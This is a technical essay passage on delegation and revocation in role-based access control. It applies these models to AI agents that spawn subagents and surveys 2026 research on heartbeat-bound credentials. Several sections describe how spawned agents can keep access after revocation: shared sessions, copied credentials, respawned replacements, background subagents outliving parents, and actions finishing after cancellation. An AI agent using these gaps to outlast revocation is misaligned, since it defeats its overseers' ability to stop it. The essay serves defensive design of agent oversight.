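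They also discuss a case in which Dave himself received PL1 from Alice. If Alice revokes Bob, they say, Bob also loses the membership he obtained from Dave. Sandhu and colleagues used the same case to introduce the difficulties of discretionary revocation, but without a definite answer. The case cannot arise in RBDM1, because Dave would be a delegated member and only original members can delegate. Removing Dave's grant is also questionable in a model that allows longer chains, because Alice has withdrawn her own grant to Bob but has left Dave in the role, apparently with permission to delegate it. If she wants to end Dave's grant to Bob as well, she can revoke Dave with a cascade, or use grant-independent authority to remove Bob alone.

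RDM2000's ban on delegating a role to a current member keeps the cascade simple but makes its result depend on who delegated first. Suppose Deloris, another lead of project 1, also wants Mark as a collaborator. The system refuses her request because Cathy has already given him PC1. If John later revokes Cathy's role with a cascade, Mark loses PC1, and Deloris has to notice and repeat her request.

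The ban doesn't prevent every overlap. If Cathy delegates PC1 to Mark and Deloris then delegates the more senior PL1 to him, he keeps PC1's permissions even when a cascading revocation ends Cathy's delegation. If Deloris delegated first, the system would refuse Cathy's delegation, since a project lead is already an implicit collaborator.

Wang and Osborn allow several delegators and remove only the grants that stem from the revoker. Each delegation's label includes the number of steps still allowed, which falls by one at each step. In one of their examples, B and C both delegate to D, with three steps and two steps allowed, respectively. D's delegation to E therefore has two labels, 2 from B's chain and 1 from C's. E's delegation to F has only the label 1, which continues B's chain.

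When B revokes D, the system follows the labels 3, 2 and 1 and deletes them. D and E keep their access through C. F loses access because C's chain has no steps left after E.

The method can delete the wrong label when two chains have the same number of steps left at the same point. Wang and Osborn say that the system can then delete either label, but their printed algorithm deletes every label with the matching number, including the one from the other delegator. Even deleting just one may be wrong, since the labels' expiry times and constraints can differ. Storing an identifier for each delegation, and for the delegation it came from, would let the system tell which label to delete.

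### Other chains of support in DW-RBAC

DW-RBAC, a model that Wainer and colleagues designed for workflow systems, checks whether each remaining delegation still has a valid chain leading back to the owner of the right, so it doesn't need to trace which grant came from which delegator. *DW-RBAC* (2007) presents delegation as a way to make workflow systems more flexible and formally defines how users make, accept and revoke delegations.

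According to Negrello and Wainer, users in DW-RBAC delegate the right to perform a particular operation on a particular object. The recipient has the right only as long as the giver does. The right to delegate is separate from the right to perform, so a manager can let an assistant distribute a task to others without letting the assistant perform it. Each delegation that can be passed on has a weight, which limits how many more times it can be passed on. One delegation supports another if the recipient of the first made the second, and the second gives no greater right and has a lower weight.

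A revocation can leave a delegation with a chain of support that is weaker than before. Negrello and Wainer's algorithm keeps the delegation but reduces its weight to what the remaining chain allows, which they call a downgrade. They give an example with five people, in which A owns the right and revokes the delegation to B:

| Delegation | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | Revoked |
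| B to C | 9 | Removed |
| C to D | 8 | 3 |
| D to E | 7 | 2 |
| E to C | 6 | 4 |
| A to E | 5 | 5 |

B no longer has the right, so B's delegation to C is removed too. C and D still have a chain from A, because A has delegated directly to E and E has delegated to C, but an ordinary cascade that followed the grants onward from B would remove them as well. A's delegation to E has a weight of 5, so the weight can be at most 4 from E to C, 3 from C to D and 2 from D to E.

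The algorithm finds these limits with a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It starts from the owner and works outward, always taking next the person who can be reached with the most weight remaining. It then reduces any delegation that exceeds its limit and deletes any that the owner's chains no longer reach. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to Δ*V*², where *V* is the number of people and Δ is the largest number of delegations connected to any one of them.

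Starting from the owner matters because C, D and E have delegated to each other in a circle. If A revoked E as well, each of the three would still have a delegation from one of the others. A system that checked only whether everyone had a current delegator would let all three keep the role indefinitely. DW-RBAC would remove them, because no chain of delegations from A would reach them. RDM2000 prevents such circles by banning delegation to current members.

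Some delegations in DW-RBAC also have conditions, for example that recipients must either be managers or belong to the marketing department and be at least 30 years old. Everyone further along the chain must meet these conditions too. A person who loses one chain of delegation can therefore keep the right only if they meet the conditions of another chain, even if they met all the conditions of the first.

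The downgrade leaves C, D and E able to delegate less far than before, whereas RDM2000's takeover moves Mark and Lewis closer to the root and may let them delegate further. DW-RBAC also keeps only people who already have a delegation from someone other than B. To keep someone whose only delegation came from B, A has to delegate to that person directly before revoking B.

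## Making a revocation reach sessions already running

A cascade or a downgrade determines which memberships the system removes from its records. But Mark uses the collaborator role (PC1) through a session, which he may have opened before the revocation. Deleting (Mark, PC1) from the records may therefore not stop him from reading project files.

In RDM2000, Rule 4 decides whether a user may do something:

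allow(u, r, p, s) ← active(u, r, s) & in(p, permissions(s))

User u may use permission p in session s if role r is active in that session and p is one of the session's permissions. The rule doesn't refer to UA or the delegation tree, so a revocation that changes only those has no effect on a running session.

### Eager and lazy enforcement

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to carry out the further removals that a cascading or strong revocation requires. Suppose John revokes Cathy from PL1 with a cascade, which should also remove Mark and Lewis from PC1. Eager enforcement does everything at once:

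1. The system authorizes John's request and removes Cathy from PL1.
2. It searches the delegation paths for memberships that came through (Cathy, PL1), and finds (Mark, PC1) and (Lewis, PC1).
3. It removes both immediately.

Lazy enforcement postpones most of the work:

1. The system authorizes John's request and marks Cathy's membership as revoked. It leaves the entries for Mark and Lewis alone.
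2. When Mark next tries to activate PC1, the system checks every membership on his path: (Mark, PC1), (Cathy, PL1) and (John, DIR).
3. Cathy's membership is no longer valid, so the system refuses the activation and removes Mark from PC1. Lewis's entry stays until he tries too.

Zhang and colleagues consider eager enforcement difficult in a distributed system because of the computation it needs. If the system reads every path, it must read 30,000 entries for 10,000 delegated memberships at depth 2. With an index by delegator, it can look up Cathy's delegates directly. Updating every server that has a copy of the records is probably harder.

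Lazy enforcement needs one change at revocation, but the system must also do a short walk every time someone activates a delegated role, even if nobody has revoked anything for months. For a member at depth 2, the system checks three entries.

The entries that lazy enforcement leaves behind cause further problems. An administrator who lists the members of PC1 still sees Mark and Lewis. Deloris can't delegate PC1 to Mark, because he still counts as a current member. If John delegates PL1 to Cathy again before Mark next logs in, the path check may find a valid (Cathy, PL1) and accept Mark's old delegation. Giving each delegation its own identifier would prevent this, because Cathy's new membership would have a different identifier from her old one.

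The check also has to distinguish cascading from noncascading revocations. If John had removed Cathy without a cascade and nobody had taken over as Mark's delegator, a check for a valid membership at every step would lock Mark out anyway.

### The claim about timing attacks

Lazy enforcement leaves a delay between John's revocation and Mark's removal. Zhang and colleagues say that the delay won't lead to timing attacks, because the system validates a membership when the user activates the role. They are right if Mark is logged out when John revokes the delegation, since the system will refuse him whenever he next tries to activate the role.

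But if Mark activated PC1 before the revocation, he has already passed the only check. Rule 4 keeps granting his requests until the session ends, and if he suspects the revocation, he has a reason to stay logged in. Cathy may be in the same position with PL1, even though John revoked her directly.

Eager enforcement alone doesn't close this gap, because the entries it deletes play no part in Rule 4. But at the moment of revocation it identifies everyone affected, so the system could end their sessions in the same operation. With lazy enforcement, the system finds out that Mark is affected only when he next activates the role, and someone with a running session doesn't need to do that.

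Expiry has the same weakness. If Daniel activates his borrowed role an hour before his 30 days run out and stays logged in, a check at activation doesn't stop him from using the role after they end. Even a five-minute lease limits his access to five minutes only if the system checks the lease during the session.

### Following the check through the police prototype

The police prototype uses the lazy method. When Mark logs in, the role service displays a list of his original and delegated memberships. PC1 is still on the list after John's cascading revocation of Cathy, because the prototype has removed only Cathy's membership and changed its status in the delegation tree. If Mark selects PC1, the role service checks his membership through the delegation and revocation service, which detects that a cascade has revoked it. The prototype establishes a session, in which Mark can request access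 to protected resources, only if the check succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave the handling of those requests out of their description because they consider it irrelevant to delegation. But it matters for revocation because it determines what happens to Mark if he was already logged in. The revocation procedure updates the database, writes to the log and notifies John and Cathy, but it has no step that ends a session. A notice alone may only encourage a dishonest user to misuse the access sooner.

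The prototype's design would allow a stricter check. It runs on ColdFusion, a web application platform that can protect individual sections of code at run time, and its access control service relies on information from the role service. The access control service would have to repeat the whole path check, because lazy enforcement leaves Mark's own membership entry in place and rechecking that entry alone would not be enough. The prototype already has a function that validates a user's role against cascading revocations, so a developer could call it before each protected section.

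### Open sessions in the RBAC standard

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) specifies a function, DeassignUser, that removes a user from a role. The proposal doesn't cover delegation, but the function has to deal with sessions in which the user has the role active. How to handle those sessions is "an implementation decision". The system may wait for them to end normally, force them to end, or inactivate the role in them.

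The formal definition contains only the second option:

∀s: s ∈ user_sessions(user) ∧ role ∈ session_roles(s) ⇒ DeleteSession(s)

Under the formula, the system deletes every session of the user in which the revoked role is active. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that the formula only illustrates forced termination, one of three options. The American national standard that grew out of their proposal, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), keeps the three options and the formula but omits the explanation. An implementer could reasonably read the formula as a requirement and the text as permission to ignore it.

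The choice makes a large difference to Mark if he has PC1 and his regular role on project 2 active in the same session:

| What the system does with the session | PC1 | His role on project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for it to end | Keeps it until he logs out | Keeps it |
| Forces it to end | Loses it at once | Has to log in again, and may lose unsaved work |
| Inactivates the role | Loses it at once | Keeps it |

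Waiting also conflicts with the standard's reference model, which requires a session's active roles to be a subset of the roles assigned to the user. If the system deletes (Mark, PC1) from UA and lets the session continue, the session breaks that requirement. Postponing the deletion until Mark logs out satisfies the requirement but also postpones the revocation. Until he logs out, CheckAccess, the function that decides each request, continues to grant his requests because, like Rule 4, it checks only the session's active roles and their permissions.

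Even forced termination can miss a session when roles form a hierarchy. Ana, the physician in the hospital example, can open a session with only the junior role of health-care provider active. If an administrator then removes her from physician, DeassignUser deletes only the sessions in which physician is active. Ana stays logged in as a health-care provider, although she belonged to that role only because she was a physician. For hierarchies, the standard redefines the functions that open sessions and activate roles, but it leaves DeassignUser unchanged. An implementation should work out which roles Ana still has and remove any others from all her sessions.

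To handle a cascade, the system would have to call DeassignUser separately for Cathy, Mark and Lewis. Eager enforcement can do that, but lazy enforcement would call it only for Cathy.

### Should the standard require sessions?

In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino object that the standard makes sessions mandatory. Some large organizations use a central product to manage accounts and permissions on many other systems, and people log in to those systems directly. The central product uses roles but has no sessions, so it can't conform to the standard. Li and colleagues would make sessions an optional component.

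They also want the standard to accept systems that allow only one active role per session. Administrators could then review each role separately instead of every combination a user might activate. To let someone use two roles together, administrators would have to create a new role that combines them, which would make the accumulation of power visible.

Li and colleagues don't discuss what should happen to an open session after DeassignUser, but they find the same kind of contradiction in DeleteInheritance, a function that removes a link from the role hierarchy. The text gives implementers two options, but the formal definition adopts only one.

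Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), in *RBAC Standard Rationale*, reply that sessions distinguish RBAC from ordinary user groups because they let people activate only some of their roles. In their view, a central product and the systems it manages can satisfy the standard together. When a user logs in, the managed system creates a local session that includes the groups the central product has given the user. This answers the objection about conformity, but a revocation could still fail, because the central product can remove Mark from a group while his local session keeps the groups he had at login.

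Limiting each session to one role would make forced termination less disruptive, because ending a session would take away only the revoked role. But Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu argue that this limit would force people to log on and off repeatedly, or lead administrators to create roles large enough to cover entire jobs. Revoking such a role would take away more access than necessary.

### How a running session learns of a revocation

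Database products differ in when a revocation takes effect. A post on Oracle FAQ (1998), a site for Oracle users, quotes Oracle's administrator guide of the time. When an administrator revokes a role, a running session keeps it until the user opens a new session or issues a SET ROLE command to re-enable the role. Revoking an individual privilege, even from a role, takes effect immediately. To stop one user at once, an administrator could therefore revoke the privilege from the role, but every other member would lose it too.

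The police prototype used an Oracle database but stored its roles in its own tables, so we can't tell from Oracle's rule how the prototype treated Mark. In Teradata, another database, changes to the database's own roles affect sessions already running, but changes to roles in an external directory affect only later sessions, according to Teradata's *Effects of Changing Directory Role Assignments*.

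A US defense security rule for applications is stricter. ATO Pathways' *The application must terminate existing user sessions upon account deletion* reproduces the rule, which requires an application to enforce a change to a user's role immediately and terminate the user's existing sessions. The September 2025 edition, in STIGViewer's *V 222549* (2025), warns of "zombie" access by people whose accounts no longer exist. It tells developers to end the sessions when they remove the account or just before. Ending them just before is risky, because the user could log in again before the account disappears. Blocking new sessions before ending the old ones is safer.

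*A Model of OASIS Role-Based Access Control* (Yao, Moody and Bacon, 2001), presented at the same conference as the first version of RDM2000, describes a system that notifies running sessions. In OASIS, the rule for activating a role can list conditions that must remain true while the role is active. When the role is activated, the system sets up an event channel for each condition. If a condition becomes false, for example because an administrator removes the user from a group, the event deactivates the role immediately.

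OASIS uses appointments instead of delegation, but RDM2000 could use the same mechanism. When Mark activated PC1, the system would subscribe his session to changes in all three memberships on his path. John's revocation of Cathy would then deactivate PC1 in Mark's session without a search of the delegation tree. If the connection between two servers fails, however, the revocation message may not arrive. Mark's session therefore has to treat a long silence as a revocation, or he keeps the role for as long as the fault lasts.

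### Checking at activation, at each request and at the final effect

A system that doesn't notify sessions has to check the membership again while Mark works. Suppose he activates PC1 at 09:00 and stays logged in for three hours. At 09:08 he requests an export of investigation records to an outside agency, and the export takes 20 minutes to prepare. At 09:10 John revokes Cathy with a cascade. The table compares a system that checks Mark's path only at activation, one that also checks it at each request, and one that does both and checks again immediately before a request takes effect.

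| Time | Event | Activation only | Also at each request | Also before the final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:08 | Mark requests the export | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 09:10 | John revokes Cathy | No change | No change | No change |
| 09:15 | Mark opens a crime report | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| 09:28 | The export is ready to send | Sent | Sent | Stopped |
| 11:50 | Mark edits a project assessment | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

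If the system checks the role only at activation, Mark can use it for 170 minutes after the revocation. If it checks at each request, he can't start anything new, but the export still goes out 18 minutes after he loses the role. The third system also stops the export. None of the three systems can take back what he read before 09:10.

Forcing Mark's session to end at 09:10 would also block the later requests, but it might not stop the export. STIGViewer's *Session Termination* reproduces a general US government control under which ending a session also ends the processes associated with it. But if the application has handed the export to a separate server, the job may not count as part of his session. Work that an AI agent has queued can keep running after a revocation in the same way.

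More frequent checks require more lookups. If Mark makes a request every five seconds, he makes 2,160 requests in three hours. Checking all three memberships on his path each time takes 6,480 lookups, compared with three if the system checks only at activation. The system could reuse each result for a minute, which would reduce the total to about 540 lookups but could leave him with access for up to a minute after a revocation. It could also combine eager enforcement with a check at each request. Eager enforcement deletes Mark's own entry, so each request would need only one lookup.

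For routine withdrawals, a check at each request is usually sufficient, and letting the export finish may be better than stopping it halfway. For payments, deletions and anything that leaves the organization, the extra check before the final effect is worthwhile. It has to be close to the effect, because John's revocation could arrive between the two. When Mark edits a database record, the system can check his membership and save the change in a single transaction, so that no revocation can come between them. It can't do the same for an e-mail to another agency, so a revocation that arrives just after the message is sent can't stop it.

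## Whether the models fit agents that hold copies of a role

Mark's export kept running after he lost his role, but it was a single job that took 20 minutes. An AI agent can leave much more behind. It is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with software tools. Many agents can spawn, or start, other agents to do part of the work, and the new agents usually need some of the first one's access. If someone then revokes the first agent's role, the others may still have copies of it.

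The models' definitions mostly allow for agents. ARBAC97 counts autonomous agents as users, and Zhang and colleagues limit RDM2000 to human beings, but only for simplicity. Barka and Sandhu's framework paper lists machine-to-machine delegation as a possible form but deals only with delegation between people.

An agent that creates other users is harder to fit in. ARBAC97 leaves the creation and deletion of users to a central task in the enterprise, and its rules apply only once a user exists. An agent that spawns another does part of that central task itself, at any hour and without an administrator.

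### Three ways to copy a role

Suppose an administrator in the police department puts an agent named Atlas in PC1, the collaborator role on project 1. Atlas spawns two more agents, Birch and Cedar, to search case files. Birch could get Atlas's access through a new membership of its own, through a session that belongs to Atlas, or through a copy of the credential (a password, key or token) with which Atlas identifies itself. These leave different records, so a revocation has different effects:

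| Role copy | What the system records for Birch | Revoking Birch alone | Revoking Atlas with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New membership | (Birch, PC1), delegated by Atlas | Removes Birch from PC1 | Removes Birch too |
| Shared session | No membership, only Atlas's session | Impossible, because there is no membership to delete | Stops Birch if the system ends the session or rechecks the role |
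| Copied credential | Nothing, because Birch's requests look like Atlas's | Impossible, for the same reason | Stops Birch only if servers recheck Atlas's role when they receive the credential |

Current products have versions of all three.

### New memberships in Microsoft Entra

Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's directory service for organizations, comes close to giving each agent its own membership. The system creates a separate identity for each agent from a blueprint, a template for agents of one type. According to Microsoft, an administrator can grant a permission to the blueprint once. All its agents, including those created later, then receive the permission if the blueprint lists the relevant application as inheritable.

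Each agent inherits permissions from its blueprint, so Birch doesn't inherit any from Atlas. If both come from the same blueprint, withdrawing a permission from the blueprint removes it from both. If an administrator granted a permission to Atlas directly, withdrawing it doesn't affect Birch, even if Atlas started Birch. The inheritance settings can't single out Birch, because they apply to every agent of the blueprint. For each application, they pass on all permissions of a given type or none.

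Birch may also have access that didn't come from the blueprint. When Entra issues an access token, it merges the inherited permissions with any that an administrator granted directly to that agent. Compass Security (2026) tested the product and found no restrictions on giving an agent roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including privileged ones such as Owner. If Birch were an Owner, removing the blueprint's permissions would leave that role in place.

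An administrator can't easily check which permissions an agent still has, because inherited permissions appear only in the agent's tokens, not on its page in the admin center. A token issued before a withdrawal presumably still lists the old permissions until it expires. Microsoft advises administrators to remove unused permissions from both the blueprint's grants and the list of permissions agents can inherit. If a permission is removed only from the grants, every agent gets it back when somebody grants it to the blueprint again.

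### Shared sessions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs its subagents within one session. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a rule that forbids a command applies to the main conversation and all its subagents. The built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules. If the user switches the main conversation to a mode that skips permission prompts, the subagents run in that mode too, whatever their own settings.

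Stopping everything is simple because there is only one set of permissions to change. To restrict Birch alone, a developer has to use a control other than revocation, such as stopping that subagent or giving it a shorter list of tools. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers building applications on Claude Code, notes that a subagent with no tool list inherits every tool available to subagents.

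In a shared session, agents can also gain access in ways that a delegation tree doesn't show. Suppose Birch, running in the background, needs permission for a command, and the user grants it for the rest of the session. The grant covers the whole session, including Atlas, and stopping Birch doesn't withdraw it. A developer can also connect a subagent to an outside tool server that the main conversation can't use. Atlas never had that connection, so removing a role from Atlas wouldn't close it.

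Stopping a parent agent may leave its children running. Subagents can spawn their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. With certain settings, a subagent in a lower layer runs in the background and can outlast the one that spawned it. Most subagents can also resume with their full history after they finish, so a list of running agents doesn't include every agent that might act later.

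### Copied credentials in AWS

On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, a program that assumes a role receives temporary credentials. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives their lifetime as 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. If Atlas passes its credentials to Birch, both act in the same role session, and AWS cannot tell their requests apart.

An administrator can make these credentials useless by denying the permissions behind them, because AWS evaluates those permissions at every request. The change may take a few minutes to spread, and the credentials themselves remain valid until they expire. AWS's documentation seems to contradict itself about whether they can be revoked. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says they cannot, while the page on disabling permissions says they can, but both pages explain that permissions are evaluated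 at every request.

The broadest option is the "Revoke active sessions" button. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, it attaches a policy to the role that denies everything to anyone who assumed the role before a cut-off about 30 seconds after the click. This stops Atlas and Birch, along with every unrelated program using the role. But the policy doesn't affect anyone who assumes the role after the cut-off, so if Atlas still has the right to do that, it can get new credentials within a minute and pass them to Birch again.

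An administrator can instead deny a single session by name. This doesn't affect the unrelated programs, but it still can't block Birch without blocking Atlas. It may also miss Birch if Birch has used the credentials to assume a second role, because this creates a new session, possibly with a different name. A cut-off on the first role wouldn't cover the new session either.

AWS partly solves this with the source identity, a label that an organization can attach when Atlas first assumes a role. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it carries over into every later session that starts from the first. A policy on the second role that denies Atlas's source identity would therefore stop Birch there too. The label identifies where the access came from, but not which agent is using it.

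A policy attached to a resource, such as a file store, can also grant access. If an administrator only removes a permission from the role, the session may still have access through that policy. An explicit denial on the role would prevent this.

### Delegating to an agent that has no role

RBDM0 requires the delegate to be an original member of another role. Barka and Sandhu forbid delegation between members of the same role because it would be meaningless: the recipient already has the permissions. When Atlas spawns Birch, Birch has no role, so Atlas can't delegate PC1 to it. If the system made Birch a member of PC1 from the start, Atlas would have nothing to delegate to it, and there would be no record of a delegation to revoke.

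ARBAC97's example rules have the same difficulty. Even a senior security officer has to enrol a user in the department's basic role, ED, before giving them any role above it. That suits an employee who stays for years, but an administrator would also have to enrol every agent that runs for two minutes.

RDM2000 can allow delegation to a recipient with no previous role. Its rule can_delegate(PC1, ∅, 2) has an empty condition, so a member of PC1 can delegate the role to any user, including a new agent. But the rule would also let Atlas delegate PC1 to any police officer. A safer condition would require the recipient to belong to a role reserved for spawned agents. Somebody would then have to put Birch in that role before Atlas could delegate PC1 to it.

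### Copies that pass for original members

RBDM0 relies on original members to protect the role by removing delegates who misuse it. Suppose Atlas delegates PC1 to Birch but gives Cedar a copy of its own credential. When Cedar asks the system to remove Birch, the system treats the request as coming from Atlas, an original member, and grants it. Cedar can also remove any officer who received PC1 from a colleague. RDM2000's grant-dependent rule would let Cedar remove Birch as well, because the system would identify Cedar as Atlas, who delegated the role to Birch.

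Recording all the copies as original members would cause the opposite problem. Original members can't remove each other, so Atlas could no longer remove Birch or Cedar, and only an administrator could. Birch and Cedar could also each remove any officer with a delegated membership.

Spawned agents should therefore be delegated members with their own credentials. The agents above them, the person responsible for the work and administrators should all be able to revoke them. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes a similar rule for the temporary access that customers give to outside product providers. Both the person who initiated the request and an administrator can end that access early.

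Even with correct records, copies may judge each other poorly. If a malicious document has misled Birch, it may also mislead Cedar, since Cedar runs the same model and may read the same files. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a related problem in agents that modify themselves and need approval before the new version goes live. Its protocol doesn't count approvals as independent if they all come from the new version's own controller, even if the approvers have different names.

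### Parents without a successor

ARBAC97 relies on a successor like Dorothy to take over a departing administrator's assignments. If Atlas crashes or finishes its task, it may have no successor, and nobody may be waiting for Birch's results. Birch's work can also lose its purpose while Atlas is still running. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes its plan.

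In some of these cases, Claude Code makes the main conversation the successor, and a background subagent that outlasts its parent reports there. This resembles the takeover that Zhang and colleagues suggest for RDM2000. Both arrangements need someone higher up, so if Atlas is at the top, its successor has to be a person, such as the officer who asked for the search. The system has to record that person's name when Atlas starts.

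By default, a spawned agent should lose its access when its parent does, unless somebody takes responsibility for it. This is the reverse of ARBAC97's default. Restarting a search of case files usually takes little work. An agent halfway through moving a database may need a few minutes to leave it in a usable state, but the organization can plan for that before the work begins.

### A supporting role for every spawned agent

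The rule that delegates lose a borrowed role when they lose their supporting role suggests a way to repair some of these problems. Barka and Sandhu wrote it for people who change jobs, and applying it to agents is an inference. The repair would work like this:

1. The department creates a role called SPAWNED, which has no permissions. A service that the agents can't alter registers each new agent as a user and makes it an original member of SPAWNED.
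2. The delegation rules include (PC1, SPAWNED) and (PC2, SPAWNED). Atlas delegates PC1 to Birch, and an agent on project 2 delegates PC2 to it.
3. The record of each delegation names SPAWNED as the supporting role.
4. To stop Birch, an officer removes (Birch, SPAWNED). Both delegations end, along with any that Birch made from them.

The officer doesn't need to know which roles Birch received or from whom. Under a delegator-only rule, Atlas and the other agent would each have to revoke its own delegation, and one of them may already have stopped running.

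The department could also create a supporting role for each job, such as RUN17 for all the agents working on one search. Deleting RUN17 would end the delegated roles of every agent on the job, even if some entries were missing from the delegation tree. But the department couldn't exempt an agent whose work somebody still needed.

Of the four models, only RBDM1 has this rule. Sandhu and colleagues reject such a rule for administrators' assignments, where eligibility matters only when the role is assigned. Their view makes sense for an employee who changes departments gradually, but it is less convincing for SPAWNED, which exists only to make an agent's roles depend on it.

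The repair applies only to delegated roles, so if an administrator made Birch an Owner in Azure, Birch would keep that role. The repair also wouldn't stop an agent that uses Atlas's session or credential, because the system would check Atlas's membership instead of the agent's own.

Atlas could also spawn a replacement as soon as Birch loses its roles. Putting Birch in a frozen role, as ARBAC97 allows, wouldn't prevent this, because the replacement would be a new user. The department would have to freeze Atlas, and the spawning service would have to refuse to create agents for a frozen parent.

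SPAWNED must also stay outside the role hierarchy. If it were junior to PC1, Birch would be an implicit member of SPAWNED through PC1. In a system that accepted implicit membership as support, the delegation would then support itself, and removing (Birch, SPAWNED) would have no effect.

A shared dependency is also a valuable target for attackers. According to Microsoft, agents in Entra authenticate with credentials held on their blueprint. Each agent therefore depends on its blueprint much as Birch would depend on SPAWNED. Datadog Security Labs warns that an attacker may gain more identities and permissions by compromising one blueprint than by compromising an ordinary Entra application. Anyone who controlled the spawning service could likewise make any number of agents eligible for the department's roles.

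### How much carries over

The best argument for using the old rules is that they operate on memberships and the grants behind them, whether the members are people or agents. Agents that spawn agents form the same kind of tree as John, Cathy and Mark, and Claude Code's three-layer limit serves the same purpose as the depth limit in RDM2000. Some recent research on agents has produced similar rules. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, revoking an agent's authority also ends the authority that its descendants derived from it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which an agent with several delegators keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains. RBDM1 treats Bob's two delegations in much the same way.

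Cascading revocation may even suit agents better than it suits officers like Mark and Lewis, whose work might still be useful after Cathy leaves. Birch exists only because Atlas needed a search done, so there is usually less reason to keep it.

The best argument against the fit is that the models assume each user is a separate, identifiable person. If Birch and Cedar act through Atlas's session or credential, the system has no separate entries for them, so rules that act on entries can't single them out.

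Copying an agent can also multiply what a role allows. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend up to 100 units and run one payment process at a time. If it splits into two agents and each receives the same grant, together they can spend 200 units and run two processes at once. Their protocol instead divides the original allowance between the new agents. Role membership can't express this division, because a user either has a role or doesn't. Anthropic's developer kit avoids the problem for money by counting subagents' requests toward the same spending limit.

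Lending a role to a colleague can also duplicate an allowance, but a police department has a limited number of officers. Claude Code by default lets an agent run 20 subagents at once and sets no limit on how many it spawns over a session. New agents may even appear during a revocation. If the system lists Birch's delegates before it takes away Birch's power to delegate, Birch can add another that isn't on the list. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore also blocks descendants that start after the revocation.

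Agents that share a session or use copied credentials have the same identity, so revocation can't stop one without stopping the others, and better revocation rules wouldn't change this. A shared session is still acceptable where stopping all the agents together is enough. Stopping them separately requires giving each agent its own identity and membership, and most of the rules then work with modest changes. Every row of the table except the last assumes these separate memberships.

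| Rule | Verdict | Reason, or what has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Every delegation expires (RBDM0) | Fits with a change | If agents can delegate further, no child's role may outlast its parent's |
| The delegate must already have another role (RBDM0) | Fits with a change | Each agent needs a supporting role when it starts |
| Only the delegator may revoke (RBDM1, and the default in RDM2000) | Fits with a change | Someone else must be able to revoke if the parent has stopped |
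| Anyone earlier in the delegation path may revoke (RDM2000) | Fits | Agents higher in the tree can stop those below |
| Any original member may revoke (RBDM0) | Fits with a change | Spawned agents must never count as original members |
| A limit on the depth of delegation (RDM2000) | Fits with a change | The number of agents needs a limit too |
| Delegates lose the role when their delegator does (RBDM1) | Fits | The child's work usually depends on the parent's |
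| Delegates lose the role when they lose their supporting role (RBDM1) | Fits with a change | The system has to record the supporting role |
| The revoker takes over the delegates of a removed member (RDM2000) | Fits with a change | The new delegator must agree to supervise them |
| Assignments remain when the person who made them leaves (ARBAC97) | Fails | A stopped parent may have no successor |
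| The system checks for revocation only when a user activates a role (RDM2000's lazy method) | Fails | An agent that is already running may never activate the role again |
| Removing one user's membership stops that user alone (all four models) | Fails for shared sessions and copied credentials | The agent has no membership of its own |

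## What agent revocation systems do and how they performed

Once Birch has its own identity and membership, an officer can revoke it without stopping the other agents. But the revocation has to reach Birch, which may be running on another organization's server or may already have queued its work. Several designs from 2026 deal with these cases. Their results come from simulations, replays, test suites and experiments, not from systems in everyday use.

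### Subagents that outlive their supervisor

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls an agent a zombie if it can still authenticate after someone has revoked its parent. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding agent starts 50 subagents to patch a company's software, each with permission to change and deploy code. The coding agent begins to write insecure patches, and the operator shuts it down. The subagents hold one-hour access tokens issued under OAuth 2.0, a common authorization standard, and can keep deploying the bad code until the tokens expire.

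Cancelling a run doesn't reliably stop its current action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six released agent frameworks and found that in all of them a tool's action could still take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled.

Deochake measures the danger by the zombie window, the longest time a subagent can still authenticate after its parent is revoked. In the paper's baseline, the window is an hour for OAuth tokens and five minutes for short-lived certificates.

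### Credentials that need a parent's heartbeat

Heartbeat-bound credentials shorten this window without sending a revocation to every subagent. The parent regularly signs a short statement, called a heartbeat, and a subagent can't authenticate without a recent one. With Atlas as the parent, the protocol works like this:

1. When Atlas spawns Birch, it derives Birch's key from its own and gives Birch a credential tied to Atlas's heartbeat key.
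2. Every 10 seconds, Atlas signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current time interval.
3. When Birch contacts a file server, the server sends a random challenge. Birch replies with its own signature and Atlas's latest heartbeat.
4. The server checks the signatures, the link between Birch and Atlas, and the age of the heartbeat. It needs only a clock and a stored copy of Atlas's public heartbeat key.

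If an officer shuts Atlas down, the heartbeats stop, and Birch soon has none that a server will accept. The zombie window has an upper limit:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

Here W_z is the zombie window, W_max is the age at which servers reject a heartbeat, Δ_h is the interval between heartbeats, and ε allows for differences between clocks. Deochake recommends a 10-second interval and gives a worst-case window of 40 seconds, so servers would accept heartbeats up to about 30 seconds old.

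The paper reports a window 90 times shorter than with OAuth, which matches the ratio of an hour to 40 seconds. Compared with a five-minute certificate, a 40-second window would be only 7.5 times shorter.

Deochake also ran experiments with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A revocation reached all 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy within the predicted time. In another experiment, malicious instructions got past the agents' other safeguards, but the agents made no tool calls after the revocation. The protocol made tool calls take 0.71% longer.

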